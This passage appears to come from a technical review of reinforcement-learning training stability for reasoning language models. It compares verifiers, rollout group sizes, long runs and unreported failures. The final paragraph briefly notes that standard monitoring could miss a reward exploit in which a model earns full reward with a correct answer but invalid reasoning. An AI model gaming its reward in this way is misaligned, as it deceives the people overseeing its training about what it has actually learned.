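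A simpler possibility is that the lenient verifier accepted more wrong answers. Skywork compared several verifiers and found that DeepScaleR's wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected more answers than Math-Verify, the one Skywork chose. JustRL doesn't report either of its verifiers' error rates, so this remains a guess. It also didn't test the lenient verifier without the length penalty, so the extra five-point loss may depend on combining the two.

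The five-point gap between recipes may not be large here. The paper gives the original model's AIME 2024 score as 52.6% in its results table, 55% in this comparison and 58% in the caption to its training curve. These scores may come from different checkpoints, but they vary by as much as the gap between recipes. The results support the team's advice to test an addition before adopting it, but they don't show that length penalties or lenient verifiers are generally harmful.

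### A plateau after 3,000 steps

*BroRL* began from the ProRL-V2 model, which had stopped improving. *BroRL* gives the model's training length as 3,000 steps, while the JustRL team's figures add up to 3,450. Liu, Lu and colleagues continued training in two runs, one that kept 16 rollouts per question and one that used 512. Both runs had a 16K length limit and used 64 GPUs.

| Training | Hours | Samples | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
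|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 225 more steps | 56.3 | 4.4 million | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 more steps | 133.8 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 more steps | 122.8 | 14.1 million | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 more steps | 173.8 | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Liu, Lu and colleagues say the older recipe stagnated and then degraded, but the decline was small. Between 225 and 535 extra steps, the mathematics score fell by 0.06 points and the logic puzzle score by 0.65, while the coding score rose. All three stayed above their starting values. The decline was much milder than the Codeforces drop in NVIDIA's first run or the collapses that Khatri and colleagues saw.

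Their explanation concerns right answers that the policy rarely samples. When a group includes a right answer, the update makes it more likely. A right answer that no rollout tries can become less likely as the policy shifts probability elsewhere. They analyse one update to a single choice of token. In that simplified case, a token with probability p contributes on average

$$
p^2(1-p)^N
$$

to the part of the update that could do this harm, where N is the number of rollouts. For a token with a probability of 1%, the factor (1 − p)^N is 0.85 with 16 rollouts and 0.006 with 512.

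Larger groups also receive uniform scores less often, because they are more likely to include a right answer to a hard question. In the experiment, the share of samples useful for training rose from 41% to 62%.

The comparison doesn't isolate group size, because the BroRL run also used more samples per hour and a higher learning rate. Khatri and colleagues kept the total number of rollouts fixed and found that using 8, 16, 24 or 32 per question made little difference to their fitted curves. Much larger groups might still help, but *BroRL* didn't test sizes between 16 and 512. With about 140 hours of training for each recipe, the larger groups raised average accuracy over more than 10,000 test items by only a third of a percentage point.

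*BroRL* supports treating the plateau as a loss of useful signal rather than a collapse. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a science and mathematics model whose training plan included larger groups. The model first learned the answer format, then went through a long optimisation stage, and finally trained with more rollouts per question.

### Larger and longer runs

Khatri and colleagues' longest runs show that larger models can also stay stable over thousands of updates. They trained an 8B model for 7,400 steps and the much larger Llama-4 Scout for 7,100. A curve fitted to the first half of the 8B run closely predicted the second half, which would be unlikely if the policy had begun to deteriorate.

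The project also had failures that its main curves don't show. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, several runs diverged partway through and performance suddenly dropped. Restarting from a stable checkpoint rescued the 8B runs, but Scout became unstable again after repeated restarts. The researchers looked for a software bug and found none.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a smooth run for its 7B reasoning model on a mixture of tasks. Reward rose steadily, the policy moved gradually away from its reference copy, and responses lengthened before levelling off. Rewards rose consistently for mathematics but fluctuated moderately for code, so an average over all tasks could hide a problem in one of them. NVIDIA's drop, similarly, was most visible on Codeforces.

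The Olmo team also tried leaving overlong wrong responses out of training. Responses became longer on average, and the extra generation time outweighed the time saved. This agrees with Skywork's finding that masking truncated responses weakens the pressure to finish. The team later released version 3.1 of RL-Zero, its 7B model trained directly from a base model, which performed considerably better than version 3.0. But comparing the two releases doesn't show when a failure occurred within either run.

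### Gaps in the record

Most of these onsets were each observed in only one run. *DAPO* warns that small differences in data or settings can grow during training and lead to very different results, so a second run might fail at another time or not at all. JustRL's two stable runs are also limited evidence, because two runs in a row would be stable a quarter of the time even if half of all such runs collapsed. Khatri and colleagues repeated their recipe three times, but only to measure variation in a stable recipe. None of these projects repeated a failing run often enough to estimate how much its onset varies.

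The sample is also narrow. Many of the longest runs used models with 1.5 billion parameters, and mathematics was the only task in most of them. Skywork's experience with DeepScaleR's data shows that results from a small model may not hold for a larger one. The JustRL team says its recipe might need more techniques for other tasks or longer training.

Teams seldom publish a failed run unless it led to a fix. The papers present nearly every failure in the table as the reason for a new method, which probably makes the fixes look more reliable than they are. The GSPO runs on Scout are an exception, because the researchers reported the failure even though restarting didn't solve it.

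Eight of the 19 failures have no reported training step, including all three of DAPO's and both of NVIDIA's. The reported steps may also be imprecise. Khatri and colleagues tested their models every 100 updates, so their validation scores can only locate a sudden drop to within 100 updates.

Few teams report regularly reading a sample of responses during training. *DAPO* recommends monitoring response length, reward, entropy and token probabilities, and the JustRL team bases its account of stability on the first three. These measures would reveal most collapses but could miss an exploit that earns the same reward as a valid solution of similar length, such as a correct final answer with invalid reasoning. Skywork's reviewers read several hundred training questions and found faults that automatic filters had missed, but Skywork's report describes no similar review of the policy's answers.
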